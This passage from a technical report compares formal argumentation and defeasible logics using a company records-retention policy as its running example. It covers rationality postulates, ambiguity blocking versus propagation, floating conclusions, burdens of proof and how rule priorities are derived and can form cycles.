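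The records policy mixes the two, because s2 concerns evidence and r2 is a norm. The last-link principle still seems right here, since weak evidence of a legal hold is a reason to ask counsel rather than to destroy the record. The weakness of s2 still counts when somebody disputes the hold itself. For example, if the register lists no hold, and the company trusts the register more than chat messages, the argument from the register defeats B₂ and the company destroys the record.

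The outcome depends on how sets of rules are compared as well as on the choice of principle. The tutorial also defines a "democratic" comparison, under which a set of rules is weaker if each of its members is weaker than some member of the other set. Since r1 is weaker than r2, the argument for deletion then loses even under weakest link. TOAST, an online tool for ASPIC+, lets the user choose between last link and weakest link. A company would have to log such settings with every decision, because the clauses and their ranking alone do not determine the answer.

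### The rationality postulates

In 2007 Martin Caminada and Leila Amgoud proposed conditions that the output of any such system should satisfy. ASPIC+ researchers state them as four postulates about each extension. A policy engine has practical reasons to satisfy all of them:

- **Sub-argument closure**: an extension that contains an argument also contains all its parts. Otherwise the engine could order staff to keep a record because it is on hold while rejecting the claim that it is on hold.
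- **Closure under strict rules**: an extension contains whatever follows from its conclusions by strict rules. If the engine concludes that a file is a record, and by definition every record has an owner, it must also conclude that the file has an owner.
- **Direct consistency**: no extension contains both a conclusion and its negation, such as a duty to delete a record and a duty not to.
- **Indirect consistency**: the conclusions remain consistent after one adds everything that follows from them by strict rules. Staff can then carry out the instructions together, as far as the strict rules describe what is possible.

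A system can violate these postulates even though each of its rules looks reasonable. Suppose that one clause sends the records of closed accounts to the archive, and a stronger clause keeps held records in the live database. A strict rule adds that a record in the archive is not in the live database:

- c ⇒ archive
- h ⇒ live
- archive → ¬live

For a held record of a closed account, the first and third rules give an argument for ¬live. This argument rebuts the argument for live, but the attack fails under the last-link principle because the archive clause is weaker. The argument for live cannot rebut it in turn, because ¬live is the conclusion of a strict rule. No attack succeeds, so the only extension contains the arguments for archive, live and ¬live.

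Allowing attacks on strict conclusions would not solve the problem, because if the two clauses had equal rank, the engine could then accept archive and live together while leaving out the strict consequences that expose the contradiction. ASPIC+ instead requires strict rules to be closed under transposition, so anyone who adds archive → ¬live must also add live → ¬archive. The stronger clause then yields an argument for ¬archive, which defeats the argument for archiving, and the record stays in the live database. A program can generate the transposed rules.

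According to the tutorial, all four postulates hold for every complete extension if the strict rules are closed under transposition or an equivalent property, the axioms are consistent, and the ranking of arguments is "reasonable". A reasonable ranking has no cycles, puts arguments with no fallible elements above all others, and depends only on the fallible elements. Last link and weakest link both qualify. If there are no strict rules and no axioms, the postulates hold under any ranking.

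Transposition makes it risky to mark a norm as strict, so strict rules are safer for definitions than for duties. Suppose the legal department wants r2 to have no exceptions and enters it as c, h → ¬d. One of its transpositions is c, d → ¬h. The hold still rests on the weak rule s2. Rule r1 supports d, and the transposed rule then concludes that the record is not on hold. Under last link, this argument defeats the argument for the hold because r1 outranks s2, and the company deletes the record. The result is wrong even though all four postulates are satisfied. The engine has inferred a fact about the hold from a duty to delete, much as one could infer in older deontic logics that nobody may place a hold.

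### Translations between the formalisms

Several translations show how far the different logics are notations for the same reasoning. To the extent that they are, a company could choose one for convenience.

Dung translated Reiter's default logic, without priorities, into his own framework. An argument is a pair (K, k), where k is a conclusion and K is a set of justifications that suffices to derive it. It attacks any argument whose justifications include ¬k. For the held record, r1 gives ({d}, d) and r2 gives ({¬d}, ¬d), and these attack each other. Dung proves that Reiter's extensions correspond exactly to the stable extensions of the resulting framework, so the translation preserves both credulous and sceptical answers. The framework also offers grounded and preferred extensions, which Reiter's logic lacks. However, every logical consequence of the facts gets its own argument, so even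 four clauses produce infinitely many arguments. The translation is therefore more useful as a theoretical result than as a way to build a program.

Defeasible logic fits Dung's framework less closely. *Argumentation semantics for defeasible logic* (Governatori, Maher and colleagues, 2004) gives Dung-style semantics for two variants of the logic. One blocks ambiguity, so later reasoning ignores a disputed claim, and the other propagates ambiguity, so doubt spreads to whatever the claim could affect. *On ASPIC+ and Defeasible Logic* (Lam, Governatori and Riveret) summarises the main result, which is that Dung's grounded extension matches the variant that propagates ambiguity and has no team defeat. The standard logic, which the records policy has used so far, differs from grounded semantics in both respects because it blocks ambiguity and has team defeat.

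Without team defeat, the result changes in the example with the marketing guideline r5, where r1 and r3 together secured deletion. In ASPIC+ the argument from r3 defeats the one from r2, which defeats the one from r1, which defeats the one from r5. The argument from r5 in turn defeats the one from r3, because neither rule has priority over the other. The grounded extension therefore contains none of the four arguments, and the program gives no answer. Lam and colleagues obtain the same result for a crusader whose general and bishop order him to kill the enemy, while his captain and priest forbid it. The general outranks the captain but not the priest, and the bishop outranks the priest but not the captain.

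*A flexible framework for defeasible logics* notes that most argumentation frameworks lack team defeat. One can work around this, since *Relative Expressiveness of Defeasible Logics* (2012) shows that variants with and without team defeat can simulate each other. But a simulation changes the rules, so an auditor would have to compare the rewritten rules with the policy.

Matching the standard logic requires changing Dung's notion of defence. In the version that Di Florio and colleagues use, a set of arguments defends an argument only if it attacks each attacker at a step before the attacker's conclusion. They call this undercutting, but it differs from undercutting in ASPIC+. They state that an argument's conclusion is then justified exactly when defeasible logic proves it. They build the superiority relation into the attacks by letting an argument attack only if its last rule is stronger.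 Taken literally, this would stop arguments whose last rules are unranked from attacking each other, and the program would accept both the duty to delete and the duty to keep, so attacks between such arguments have to count as well.

With this change, C no longer reinstates A, because C attacks B's conclusion but none of the steps before it, and so does not defend A in the required sense. The program accepts C but not A. The company must delete the record either way, but a log based on Dung's framework would list r1 and r3 as grounds, while the program's log would list only r3. A translation can therefore preserve every conclusion but change the recorded grounds.

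The results above also concern rules without deontic operators. Di Florio and colleagues remark that an argumentation semantics is particularly hard to build for the logic with these operators. In *A deontic argumentation framework*, Governatori and colleagues construct arguments directly from the elements of defeasible deontic logic, including contrary-to-duty obligations and preferences about permissions. But Governatori and Rotolo (2023) reported that the two policies on ambiguity still had no formal treatment in that logic. A company that needs r4, the duty to report a breach, cannot assume that the equivalences proved for the simpler logic hold for its rules.

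## Where the systems disagree on the same rules

Suppose the legal department adds two clauses about when a hold exists. The first says that a litigation notice places a record on hold. The second says that a record is not on hold once the parties have settled the claim. If h means that the record counts as on hold today, the clauses become:

- r7: notice ⇒ h
- r8: settled ⇒ ¬h

A customer has closed her account, and the company has received a litigation notice and settled her claim. The clauses on the notice and the settlement both apply, and nobody has ranked them, so it is unclear whether the hold is in force. Clause r2 outranks r1, and counsel has not released anything. Whether the company must delete the record depends on how the program treats the doubt about the hold, which no clause specifies.

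### Blocking and propagating ambiguity

A claim is ambiguous if one chain of reasoning supports it, another supports its opposite, and the superiority relation does not resolve the conflict. Here h is ambiguous. With d again standing for the duty to delete, standard defeasible logic, which blocks ambiguity, reasons as follows:

1. r7 and r8 both apply and neither beats the other, so neither h nor ¬h is provable (−∂h, −∂¬h).
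2. r2 has h as a condition, so it drops out.
3. r1 applies, and no applicable rule opposes it, so the company must delete the record (+∂d).

The variant that propagates ambiguity replaces the tag ∂ with δ and adds a weaker tag, σ, for claims that are merely supported. In the version that Lam and colleagues set out, a claim is supported if some rule for it has supported conditions and no stronger rule against it has provable ones. Proving a claim works as before, except that an opposing rule now drops out only if one of its conditions lacks even support. The same clauses then give a different result:

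1. r7 applies and r8 is not stronger, so h is supported (+σh). So is ¬h, by the same reasoning.
2. Neither is provable (−δh, −δ¬h).
3. r1 supports deletion. The opposing rule r2 has supported conditions, and r1 does not beat it, so there is no duty to delete (−δd).
4. r2 cannot establish a duty to keep the record either, because that would take a proof of h (−δ¬d).

Dung's grounded semantics gives the same result as the second engine. The arguments from r7 and r8 attack each other. The argument from r8 also attacks the argument for keeping the record, which relies on the hold, and the argument for keeping the record attacks the one for deletion. Every argument about the hold or the deletion has an attacker, so the program has none it can accept first, and the grounded extension contains no duty.

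Ranking r7 and r8 would make all these systems agree again, but someone would have to foresee the clash. Without a ranking, the result depends on the choice of software. *Interdefinability of defeasible logic and logic programming under the well-founded semantics* (2011) notes that the well-founded semantics, a common way of interpreting logic programs, also propagates ambiguity. An engineer who translates the clauses into a program that uses this semantics may therefore choose propagation without noticing.

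Lawyers can find cases that support either policy. *Annotated Defeasible Logic* (Governatori and Maher, 2017) describes a trial with two equally reliable pieces of evidence, one that the defendant was responsible and one that he was not. He is guilty if he was responsible, and otherwise the law presumes him not guilty. A blocking logic treats responsibility as unproved and so returns "not guilty", while a propagating logic reaches no verdict.

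Suppose the state compensates people who were wrongly accused, a "not guilty" verdict establishes that the accusation was wrong, and by default nobody gets compensation. Under the blocking logic, a man gets compensation even though half of the evidence incriminates him. Under the propagating logic, no conclusion follows about whether he gets any. Governatori and Maher find both results unsatisfactory because the law should refuse compensation unless his innocence is beyond reasonable doubt.

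Norms, like evidence, can be ambiguous. In *Deontic Ambiguities in Legal Reasoning* (2023), Governatori and Rotolo extend both policies to defeasible deontic logic. One example is the Sea-Watch 3, which brought rescued migrants into the port of Lampedusa in 2019 despite an Italian ban. A judge later held that the international law of the sea prevailed, but the example assumes that neither the duty to rescue nor the ban has priority. Neither a duty to rescue nor a duty to refrain can then be proved, so rescuing and refraining are both weakly permitted. They add a rule that makes it a crime for an official to force a crew to rescue people when the crew may refrain. An official could then go to prison merely because nobody had settled which norm prevailed. They argue that criminal law resolves doubt in favour of the accused, so a weak permission must not hold where a punishment depends on it.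 A company would need the same safeguard if it disciplined managers for ordering the deletion of files that staff may keep.

### Floating conclusions

Unresolved conflicts can also arise between clauses that lead to the same instruction. Suppose that there has never been a notice or a hold, and that the record of a closed account contains both an invoice and a complaint. The tax department counts every record with an invoice as a tax record. The complaints team says that a record with a complaint is a complaint file and therefore not a tax record. Each department requires the company to keep its own records:

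- r9: invoice ⇒ tax
- r10: complaint ⇒ ¬tax
- r11: tax ⇒ ¬d
- r12: complaint, ¬tax ⇒ ¬d

r11 and r12 both outrank r1, but nobody has ranked r9 against r10. The framework has two preferred extensions. In one the record is a tax record, in the other it is a complaint file, and in both the company must keep it. The duty to keep it is a floating conclusion, which means that every extension contains it but the arguments for it are incompatible.

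A blocking engine orders the company to delete this record. It cannot prove either classification, so r11 and r12 drop out and r1 is unopposed. Together the two examples produce every possible answer:

| System | Disputed hold | Disputed classification |
|---|---|---|
| Defeasible logic that blocks ambiguity | Delete | Delete |
| Defeasible logic that propagates ambiguity, or grounded semantics | No duty | No duty |
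| Whatever holds in every preferred extension | No duty | Keep |

Most people would want the company to keep the record in the second case. David Makinson and Karl Schlechta argued in 1991 that a sceptical reasoner should accept such conclusions. They thought that requiring one argument that belongs to every extension was an oversimplification, and that it was enough for every extension to support the conclusion, even if by different arguments.

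Horty (2002), in *Skepticism and floating conclusions*, compares accepting a floating conclusion to the classical inference that if B or C is true, and each implies A, then A is true. The comparison works only if one of the extensions must be right, and Horty doubts that a sceptic has to assume this.

Horty's counterexample concerns a man whose parents are both about to die, each with half a million dollars. He wants to put a large deposit on a yacht, but he will lose the deposit unless he inherits from at least one parent. His brother writes that their father is leaving his money to the brother and their mother is leaving hers to the man. His sister writes that their mother is leaving her money to the sister and their father is leaving his to the man. Both siblings have always been reliable. The man inherits half a million dollars in each extension, but most people to whom Horty presented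 the case were suspicious of this conclusion. At least one of the siblings is wrong, so perhaps both are, and the man will inherit nothing.

Horty answers the objection that any defeasible conclusion can turn out to be wrong by supposing that the man first hears only from his brother and then receives his sister's letter. If the second letter should make him less confident that he will inherit, a floating conclusion is less secure than one supported by a single unopposed argument. A sceptic can then coherently reject floating conclusions and accept unopposed ones.

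Prakken, in *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning*, replies that such examples contain an unstated rule that a contradiction between two witnesses is a reason to stop relying on either. Writing this rule as an undercutter defeats both arguments, so no floating conclusion remains. Floating conclusions can still be accepted where the conflict discredits nobody. In Prakken's legal example, a norm has two competing interpretations, and the defendant has committed a tort under both. Prakken sees no reason why the judge should have to choose between them.

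The reply is convincing for the records policy. The invoice and the complaint are both in the file, and the departments disagree only about what the file counts as. The case would be different if two clerks had described a missing file from memory, one as a tax record and the other as a complaint file. Both could be misremembering, and the file could be an ordinary record that r1 requires the company to delete.

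Schuster, Broersen and Prakken (2023), in *On Floating Conclusions*, object that appealing to unstated rules leaves unexplained why some examples seem to contain them and others do not. They compare ten examples and propose accepting floating conclusions by default. They give two reasons for rejecting one: the conflict discredits the sources, as with the yacht, or there is a plausible compromise from which the conclusion does not follow. In one of Horty's examples, Carol works in one suburb of Washington and her husband works in another. People tend to live where they work and also where their spouse lives, but it would be rash to conclude that Carol lives in one of the two suburbs, because the couple may well live in the city between them. The paper's evidence comes from informally asking people for their intuitions, not from a scientific study.

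They also describe a case whose outcome depends on the legal system. The police find stolen jewellery in a man's car, and he either stole it or bought stolen goods, both of which are crimes. On their account, German law allows a court to convict him of the lesser offence, while Dutch law requires evidence of which crime he committed. Presumably a company can also choose whether to accept a floating conclusion or require proof of which branch applies. It should write that choice down, because an auditor may otherwise ask which clause was the ground for the decision. The two branches may also agree only for a limited time. If the company keeps tax records for seven years and complaint files for two, the duty to keep the record is a floating conclusion for two years and then ends.

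Some formal systems reject floating conclusions by discarding two equally strong arguments as soon as they conflict. Prakken shows that this can make a reasoner less cautious. Suppose Dixon is a Quaker, which suggests that he is a pacifist, and a Republican, which suggests that he is not. Suppose also that pacifists do not own guns, but that people in Chicago, where Dixon lives, tend to own one. A reasoner who discards both arguments about pacifism has no argument left against the Chicago rule and concludes that Dixon has a gun. The disputed hold has the same structure, with the deletion corresponding to the gun.

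Makinson and Schlechta called an argument like the one for Dixon's pacifism a zombie, because nobody can accept it but it can still block other arguments. Grounded semantics rejects floating conclusions but still lets zombies block other arguments, so a company can use it to reject floating conclusions without ordering the deletion of records whose hold is disputed.

### Doubt, cost and the burden of proof

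*A flexible framework for defeasible logics* suggests that propagation may be preferable when a wrong conclusion would have serious consequences, because it allows fewer conclusions. This favours using propagation to decide whether to delete a record. If the company wrongly keeps a record tonight, it can still delete that record next week, but it may never recover one that it wrongly deletes.

Failing to act can also cause harm. Suppose a clause requires the company to lock an account when a customer reports a stolen password, and other clauses leave it disputed whether the report is genuine. A propagating engine may derive no duty to lock the account, and the thief can empty it in the meantime. Because the company can easily undo a mistaken lock but not a mistaken delay, it should lock the account on weaker grounds. Horty considers a similar objection to the yacht example, that many people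 would accept the floating conclusion if the deposit were only one dollar. He replies that a logic would then have to sort conclusions by how firmly the premises support them, not only determine which ones follow.

Blocking can also favour inaction. Suppose the policy required the company to keep the records of closed accounts, and a stronger clause required deletion if a record is not on hold. The deletion clause would then depend on the disputed claim, so under blocking the company would have to keep the record. In effect, blocking places the burden of proof on whoever relies on the disputed claim. Reversing the wording therefore moves the burden from the legal department, which has to establish the hold under the original wording, to whoever wants to delete. The drafters probably never thought of choosing between "delete unless held" and "keep unless free of holds" as assigning the burden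 of proof.

Courts assign such burdens openly. In another example from Governatori and Maher, A has injured B and claims self-defence. B may have threatened A, which would justify the injury, but A was much stronger than B, which suggests it was unjustified. Nothing settles this conflict. In a civil case, a credible argument that the injury was unjustified is enough, so A is liable. A criminal case requires more sceptical reasoning, so A is not criminally liable.

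Governatori had earlier proposed matching standards of proof with the tags of defeasible logic:

| Standard of proof | Tag |
|---|---|
| Substantial evidence | σ (supported) |
| Preponderance of evidence | ∂ (provable when ambiguity is blocked) |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | δ (provable when ambiguity is propagated) |

The tags record only how an argument fares against opposing arguments, not how strong the evidence is, so a single weak rule that nothing opposes yields a conclusion "beyond reasonable doubt". But a legal department can more easily decide whether deletion should require proof beyond reasonable doubt than whether it wants σ or ∂ in a proof condition.

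### Several standards in one rule base

Annotated defeasible logic allows each condition in a rule to have its own tag, so one rule can apply different standards of proof to different conditions. A condition tagged "free" follows the standard that applies to the rule's conclusion. In the compensation example, the rule that awards compensation requires δ ¬guilty, and everything else is free. With blocking as the general policy, the defendant is not guilty, but he gets no compensation because the stricter condition, δ ¬guilty, fails.

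The records policy could separate the duty to delete from the order that the overnight program carries out:

- r13: δ d ⇒ purge

For the disputed hold, d is provable under blocking but not under propagation, so r13 does not apply and the program leaves the file alone. The company can ask counsel about every record that it has a duty to delete but no order to purge. The clauses on locking stolen accounts could use blocking, the weaker standard.

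Prakken and Sartor build burdens and standards of proof into ASPIC+. They change the definition of defeat so that the standard of proof affects which attacks succeed. They also distinguish default burdens of proof from inverted ones.

Annotations probably add little to the running time. Governatori and Maher say a program can compute the conclusions in quadratic time, and they conjecture that linear time is possible, with a larger constant factor than for a single variant.

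The people who maintain the rules may face a greater difficulty, because a stricter annotation does not always lead to more cautious conclusions. Suppose the legal department wants to take holds seriously and changes the condition of r2 from h to δ h. A hold that is provable only under blocking then no longer triggers r2, so r1 is unopposed and the company has to delete more records. Raising the standard for an exception makes the general rule apply more often, so someone has to check each annotation against everything that depends on it.

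A company can also leave its clauses without annotations and run the whole rule base twice, once with ambiguity blocking and once with ambiguity propagation. Each run takes linear time. If both variants use team defeat, everything provable under propagation is also provable under blocking. Any conclusion that appears only in the blocking run therefore depends on disregarding an unresolved conflict. Both deletions in the table above would be among these conclusions.

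## Computing which rule prevails

Every answer about the held record has depended on the entry r2 > r1 in the superiority relation, which someone at the company had to write. A program can also derive such entries from the content of the clauses or from facts about who issued them and when. *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) describes how the legal principles of specificity, rank and date each create an entry when two applicable norms conflict. Specificity needs the least extra information because, according to *On resolving conflicts between arguments* (2022), a program can derive it from the rules themselves, whereas someone has to add any other legal preference to the theory.

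### Defining specificity

A(r) is again the set of conditions of rule r. By the simplest test, r is more specific than s if A(s) is a proper subset of A(r). In the records policy, {c} ⊂ {c, h} ⊂ {c, h, g}, so r2 beats r1 and r3 beats r2. This is the ranking the company entered by hand.

This test misses conditions that only background knowledge connects. Suppose another clause forbids deleting anything in the litigation archive, a ⇒ ¬d, and the archive accepts only records of closed accounts. The set {a} does not contain c, although every archived record falls under r1. A better test uses a set K of strict background rules, here a → c. Rule r is then more specific than s if:

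K ∪ A(r) ⊢ A(s), but K ∪ A(s) ⊬ A(r)

The archive clause is more specific than r1 by this test. K has to leave out the facts of the case, because otherwise the conditions of both rules would follow from K alone, and neither rule would be more specific.

Some background connections have exceptions. Brewka's *Well-Founded Semantics for Extended Logic Programs with Dynamic Preferences* gives an example in which students are adults, adults normally have jobs, and students normally do not. If Peter is a student, we prefer the rule about students to the rule about adults. But if a few students are minors, "students are adults" becomes a defeasible rule and is no longer part of the background knowledge K.

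In 1985 David Poole proposed a test that also covers such cases, because it compares whole arguments. A set of statements activates an argument if the argument's conclusion follows from the set by the argument's defeasible rules and the strict rules together, but not by the strict rules alone. One argument is more specific than another if every set that activates it also activates the other, but not the reverse. "Peter is a student" activates both arguments about Peter, since students are usually adults. "Peter is an adult" activates only the argument that he has a job, so the argument that he has none is more specific.

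### Where specificity depends on the wording

Suppose a marketing guideline of 2025 tells staff to keep the records of premium customers:

- r14: p ⇒ ¬d

The conditions of r1 and r14 overlap, but neither includes the other, because some premium customers have open accounts and some closed accounts belong to ordinary customers. Specificity therefore does not rank the two rules. It also would not have ranked r1 and r2 if the legal department had left closed accounts out of r2 and forbidden the deletion of any held record, h ⇒ ¬d. Because that clause protects more records than r2 does, it is no longer more specific than r1.

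The encoder can also change the result without changing what a clause covers. Suppose someone encodes r2 in two steps, with "frozen" as an intermediate concept:

- c, h ⇒ frozen
- frozen ⇒ ¬d

*Defeasible Logic Programming* uses a version of Poole's test in which an activation set may contain any statement that the program can derive, including "frozen". That statement activates the argument against deletion but not the argument from r1. Neither argument is then more specific, so the hold no longer takes priority.

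Marking a clause as strict rather than defeasible may also decide a conflict in advance. In *David Poole's Specificity Revised* (2013), the argument that Edna the emu cannot fly beats the argument that she can, because the first uses only strict rules and the second uses a defeasible rule about birds. *The RatioLog Project* (2015), which applied Poole's idea to choosing between candidate answers to questions, reports no obvious way to classify the rules as general or defeasible.

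### Adding rank and date

For the other two principles, each rule needs metadata. Assume that the two departments have equal rank, below the company as a whole:

| Rule | Conditions | Issued by | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | c | Company | 2024 |
| r2 | c, h | Legal department | 2021 |
| r3 | c, h, g | Legal department | 2021 |
| r14 | p | Marketing department | 2025 |

Specificity favours r2 over r1, while rank and date both favour r1. The company therefore has to put the principles in order, and the program ranks each pair of conflicting clauses by the first principle that distinguishes them. (Such an order is a rule about rules, or meta-policy, a device that AgenticRei, a policy system for AI agents, also uses.) The six possible orders give these results:

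| Order of the principles | r1 against r2 | r1 against r14 |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity, rank, date | Keep | Delete |
| Specificity, date, rank | Keep | Keep |
| Rank first, the others in either order | Delete | Delete |
| Date first, the others in either order | Delete | Keep |

Rule r3 beats r2 in every order, because only specificity distinguishes them.

A company that wants to protect held records and keep marketing from overriding a company-wide policy has to choose the first order. But this order also lets every department get around the policy. If marketing rewrites its guideline to cover "closed accounts of premium customers", r14 becomes c, p ⇒ ¬d, which is more specific than r1 and so beats it. An encoder might well add c without considering this effect, since no clause requires the company to delete the records of open accounts.

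The company could instead rank the legal department above the company-wide policy and apply rank before any other criterion. This protects r2 and defeats the marketing guideline, however narrowly marketing words it. But it also gives priority to everything else the legal department issues, including clauses unrelated to lawsuits.

Courts face the same clash of principles. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues describe Charlie, the immigrant son of an Italian, who applies to join the Italian army under a 1992 law. The army rejects him, citing the constitution, which ranks higher than the law. His lawyer replies that the law is more specific because it explicitly covers foreigners who join the army to obtain citizenship. Both sides agree on the facts, the norms and their interpretation, and disagree only about which norm prevails.

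A lawyer or auditor may want to know whether a different ranking of the rules would have changed the outcome. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues prove that deciding whether a theory's conclusions can be revised by changing only its superiority relation (the ranking of its rules) is NP-complete in general, so no known method is efficient for every rule base.

### Priorities as conclusions

A single order of principles for the whole company can't vary with the subject of a clause. The company may want specificity to outweigh rank when a clause concerns a legal hold, but not when it concerns marketing. To express this, it needs rules whose conclusions are priorities between principles.

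Brewka's system gives rules names and adds a symbol for "is preferred to", so that one rule can be about others. In his example, a woman has a security interest in a ship, meaning that the ship is collateral for a debt. She wants to know whether this interest is "perfected", which roughly means that it holds against other creditors. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a state law, taking possession of the ship is enough, and she has done so. Under the federal Ship Mortgage Act, she would have to file a financing statement, and she has not.

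The code is newer, but the act has the higher rank. Brewka writes *lex posterior*, which favors the code, and *lex superior*, which favors the act, as defeasible rules. They block each other, so the program reaches no conclusion about the ship. When Brewka adds the statement that *lex superior* prevails over *lex posterior* here, the program derives that the act prevails, and then that the interest is not perfected.

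Prakken and Sartor developed a similar system in 1996 and 1997, in which a proof is a dispute between a proponent and an opponent. A conclusion is justified if the proponent can always leave the opponent without a reply. In the records policy, the proponent argues from r2 that the company must keep the record, and the opponent answers with r1. The proponent then argues that r2 prevails because it is more specific. The opponent can object that r1 is newer or ranks higher. To win, the proponent needs an answer to both objections, such as a clause that puts specificity first for legal holds.

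In Horty's variable priority theories, the program guesses a set of conclusions, extracts the ranking it contains, and checks that prioritised default logic with this ranking produces the same set. If nobody has ranked the principles against each other, r2 prevails in one extension and r1 in another.

Defeasible logic can work in a similar way. In *Defeasible logic with dynamic priorities*, Antoniou derives priorities within the deduction itself instead of taking them from an external list, so the program must prove t > s to meet the proof condition. Olivieri (2024), in *Dynamic superiorities in Defeasible Logic*, also computes superiorities case by case and gives efficient algorithms for doing so.

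*Reasoning about preferences in argumentation frameworks* extends Dung's theory with arguments about which of two other arguments is preferred. A preference argument attacks the attack that one of those arguments makes on the other. "r2 is more specific" removes the attack by the argument for deletion on the argument against it, and "r1 is newer" removes the attack in the other direction. These two preference arguments then attack each other, and a third can determine which prevails.

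All these systems need someone to state the final priority between principles. If the company does not rank specificity against date, none of them yields a justified answer about the held record. The advantage is that people argue about a few general principles and their exceptions, and the log can record why r2 prevailed.

Computing which rule prevails seems manageable. Brewka's algorithm takes time proportional, at worst, to the cube of the number of rules. But his system also needs a statement of transitivity for every triple of rule names, which means 125 million statements for 500 rules. He therefore recommends generating them only when the program needs them.

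### Priorities that form a cycle

Derived priorities can form a cycle even when every step looks reasonable. Take the order that gave both of the results the company wanted (specificity, then rank, then date) and the original marketing guideline, which mentions only premium customers:

- r3 > r2, because r3 is more specific
- r2 > r1, because r2 is more specific
- r1 > r14, because neither is more specific and r1 has the higher rank
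- r14 > r3, because neither is more specific, their ranks are equal and r14 is newer

All four clauses apply when counsel releases the hold on the record of a premium customer who has closed her account. In standard defeasible logic, team defeat establishes a duty to delete the record, because r3 beats r2 and r1 beats r14. It also establishes a duty to keep the record, because r2 beats r1 and r14 beats r3. Standard definitions, such as the one in *Relative Expressiveness of Defeasible Logics II* (2021), rule out such cycles in the superiority relation, but metadata can produce them.

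In Brewka's system, neither duty follows if the company enters the principles as defeasible rules. The system assumes that preference is transitive and that two rules cannot each be preferred to the other, so any three of these priorities imply that the fourth is false. Each priority is therefore blocked by the other three. Brewka discusses a smaller cycle in which each of two rules concludes that the other is preferable. His earlier system had no extension for this case, and the later one draws no conclusion from the two rules. Prakken and Sartor's treatment of preferences, which Brewka calls "very close to ours", should also leave both duties unjustified.

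In Horty's system an extension can contain any three of the four priorities but never all four. Each of the four resulting extensions ranks a different rule highest. The company must delete the record in the two that rank r1 or r3 highest, and keep it in the two that rank r2 or r14 highest. A sceptical reasoner again finds no duty.

According to *Superiority*, part of the documentation for the defeasible-logic engine Spindle, superiority is not automatically transitive, so users must declare r3 > r1 even if they have declared r3 > r2 and r2 > r1. Without transitivity, none of the four priorities contradicts another, and a program that derived them all could prove both duties again unless it separately checked for cycles. A single check before the program runs is not enough if some priorities have conditions, because a cycle may then arise only for certain records.

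### A calculus that relies on dates

Olson and colleagues avoid most of this machinery by comparing the acts that norms govern. Their calculus distinguishes three kinds of conflict:

- In a direct conflict, both norms govern the same act.
- In an indirect conflict, one act is a way of doing the other, as helping to cook is a way of cooking.
- In an intersecting conflict, the acts overlap but neither includes the other, as with cooking vegetables and helping to cook.

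In each case the norms must also apply in overlapping contexts and appear inconsistent about the shared acts. The calculus detects real conflicts using the inheritance rule of standard deontic logic, by which a duty to perform an act implies a duty to perform any more general act. Prohibitions extend to more specific acts, so a ban on cooking implies a ban on cooking peppers. Duties and prohibitions also extend to narrower contexts, so one that holds on Monday holds on Monday morning. The calculus stores each statement with its date, and a later contradictory statement blocks the inheritance where the two overlap.

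Olson and colleagues prove twelve theorems about the resulting verdicts. When a person says "you must cook on Monday" and "you cannot cook vegetables in the morning", the ban holds whichever statement came first. The two statements do not conflict, since one can obey both by cooking something else. Olson and colleagues therefore call *lex specialis* a red herring, even though such cases resemble it. In their view, the more specific norm prevails in these cases because duties do not pass downwards to more specific acts, so no separate principle is needed. *Lex posterior*, by contrast, follows from the way contradictory statements block inheritance.

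This argument works when a norm covers a more specific act, but not when it covers more specific circumstances. A duty to delete a record and a ban on destroying the disk are compatible if the company can delete the record some other way. But r1 and r2 govern the same act, and r2 is narrower only because it adds the hold. They conflict directly, and r1 prevails because it is later. If specificity had decided the conflict, r2 would have prevailed.

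The order in which norms are issued can also defeat a specific duty by accident. Clause r4, issued in 2021, requires staff to tell counsel about a deleted record. Suppose the company later forbids staff to discuss customer records with anyone. Under one theorem, a later general prohibition completely defeats an earlier, more specific duty, so staff would no longer have a duty to tell counsel. If the company had issued the clauses in the opposite order, r4 would have survived as an exception. Under a traditional legal maxim, however, a later general law does not repeal an earlier special one.

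The maxim seems better suited to companies, because whoever wrote the confidentiality clause may never have read r4. Olson and colleagues intend the calculus for a machine that keeps track of one person's changing wishes, as when a sister first refuses help with the cooking and later asks for it, and it suits that setting better. They name *lex superior* but do not model it, and they leave merging the norms of several people or institutions to future work.

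### Fewer entries, but more hidden decisions

Suppose n rules bear on the same act, half requiring it and half forbidding it. Each rule conflicts with every rule on the other side, so there are n²/4 conflicting pairs. With 40 rules there are 400 pairs, and in an engine without automatic transitivity someone may have to enter a priority for each. If priorities are derived instead, the company records a rank and a date for each rule, 80 values in all, and decides the order of the three principles. It usually has the dates already, and many rules share a rank.

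A simple ordered list of the 40 rules would need even less, but it would not include reasons for the order. If the log records "r2 > r1, more specific", an auditor can check that reason and a lawyer can dispute it.

However, the formula also ranks pairs that nobody at the company has considered. Whoever wrote r1 may have meant it to cover held records, assumed it did not, or never thought about holds. The program cannot distinguish these cases, and its output looks equally firm in each. Even a correct date can mislead, because the 2024 edition of the Records Policy may repeat a clause from before the Legal Hold Procedure existed.

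A more cautious program would rank one rule above another only when no principle favours the second, and would refer the remaining pairs to people. Of the four conflicting pairs among r1, r2, r3 and r14, it would rank two, r3 > r2 and r14 > r3. It would refer r1 and r2, where specificity opposes rank and date, and r1 and r14, where rank opposes date. If the company gave the answers it wanted all along, r2 > r1 and r1 > r14, those answers would complete the same cycle as before. Someone would then have to decide whether a release from counsel outweighs the marketing guideline, which the program had decided by comparing their dates, 2025 and 2021.

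## Amending and repealing rules over time

Departments amend clauses, repeal them and occasionally declare that one should never have applied, so a clause may not have the single date and wording that a ranking by date assumes. A deletion that r1 required in March may have no basis in June's policy. An auditor has to know which version governed the deletion and whether the later change applies to it retroactively.

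### Removing an unwanted duty

Alchourrón and Makinson (1981), in *Hierarchies of Regulations and their Logic*, placed a partial ordering on the regulations of a legal code in order to overcome logical imperfections in the code itself. In 1985 they and Peter Gärdenfors published a general theory of how a set of beliefs changes, known as AGM after their initials. AGM applies to sets that already contain everything that follows from them, and *Studies on Brutal Contraction and Severe Withdrawal* (2016) describes its three operations:

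- Expansion adds a sentence and whatever then follows.
- Contraction removes sentences until the set no longer implies a given one.
- Revision adds a sentence and, where necessary, removes others to keep the set consistent.

Repealing a norm resembles contraction, and amending one resembles revision. *Norm-system revision* develops this analogy and uses "derogation" for removal in general. In this report, "derogation" means only limiting a norm by an exception.

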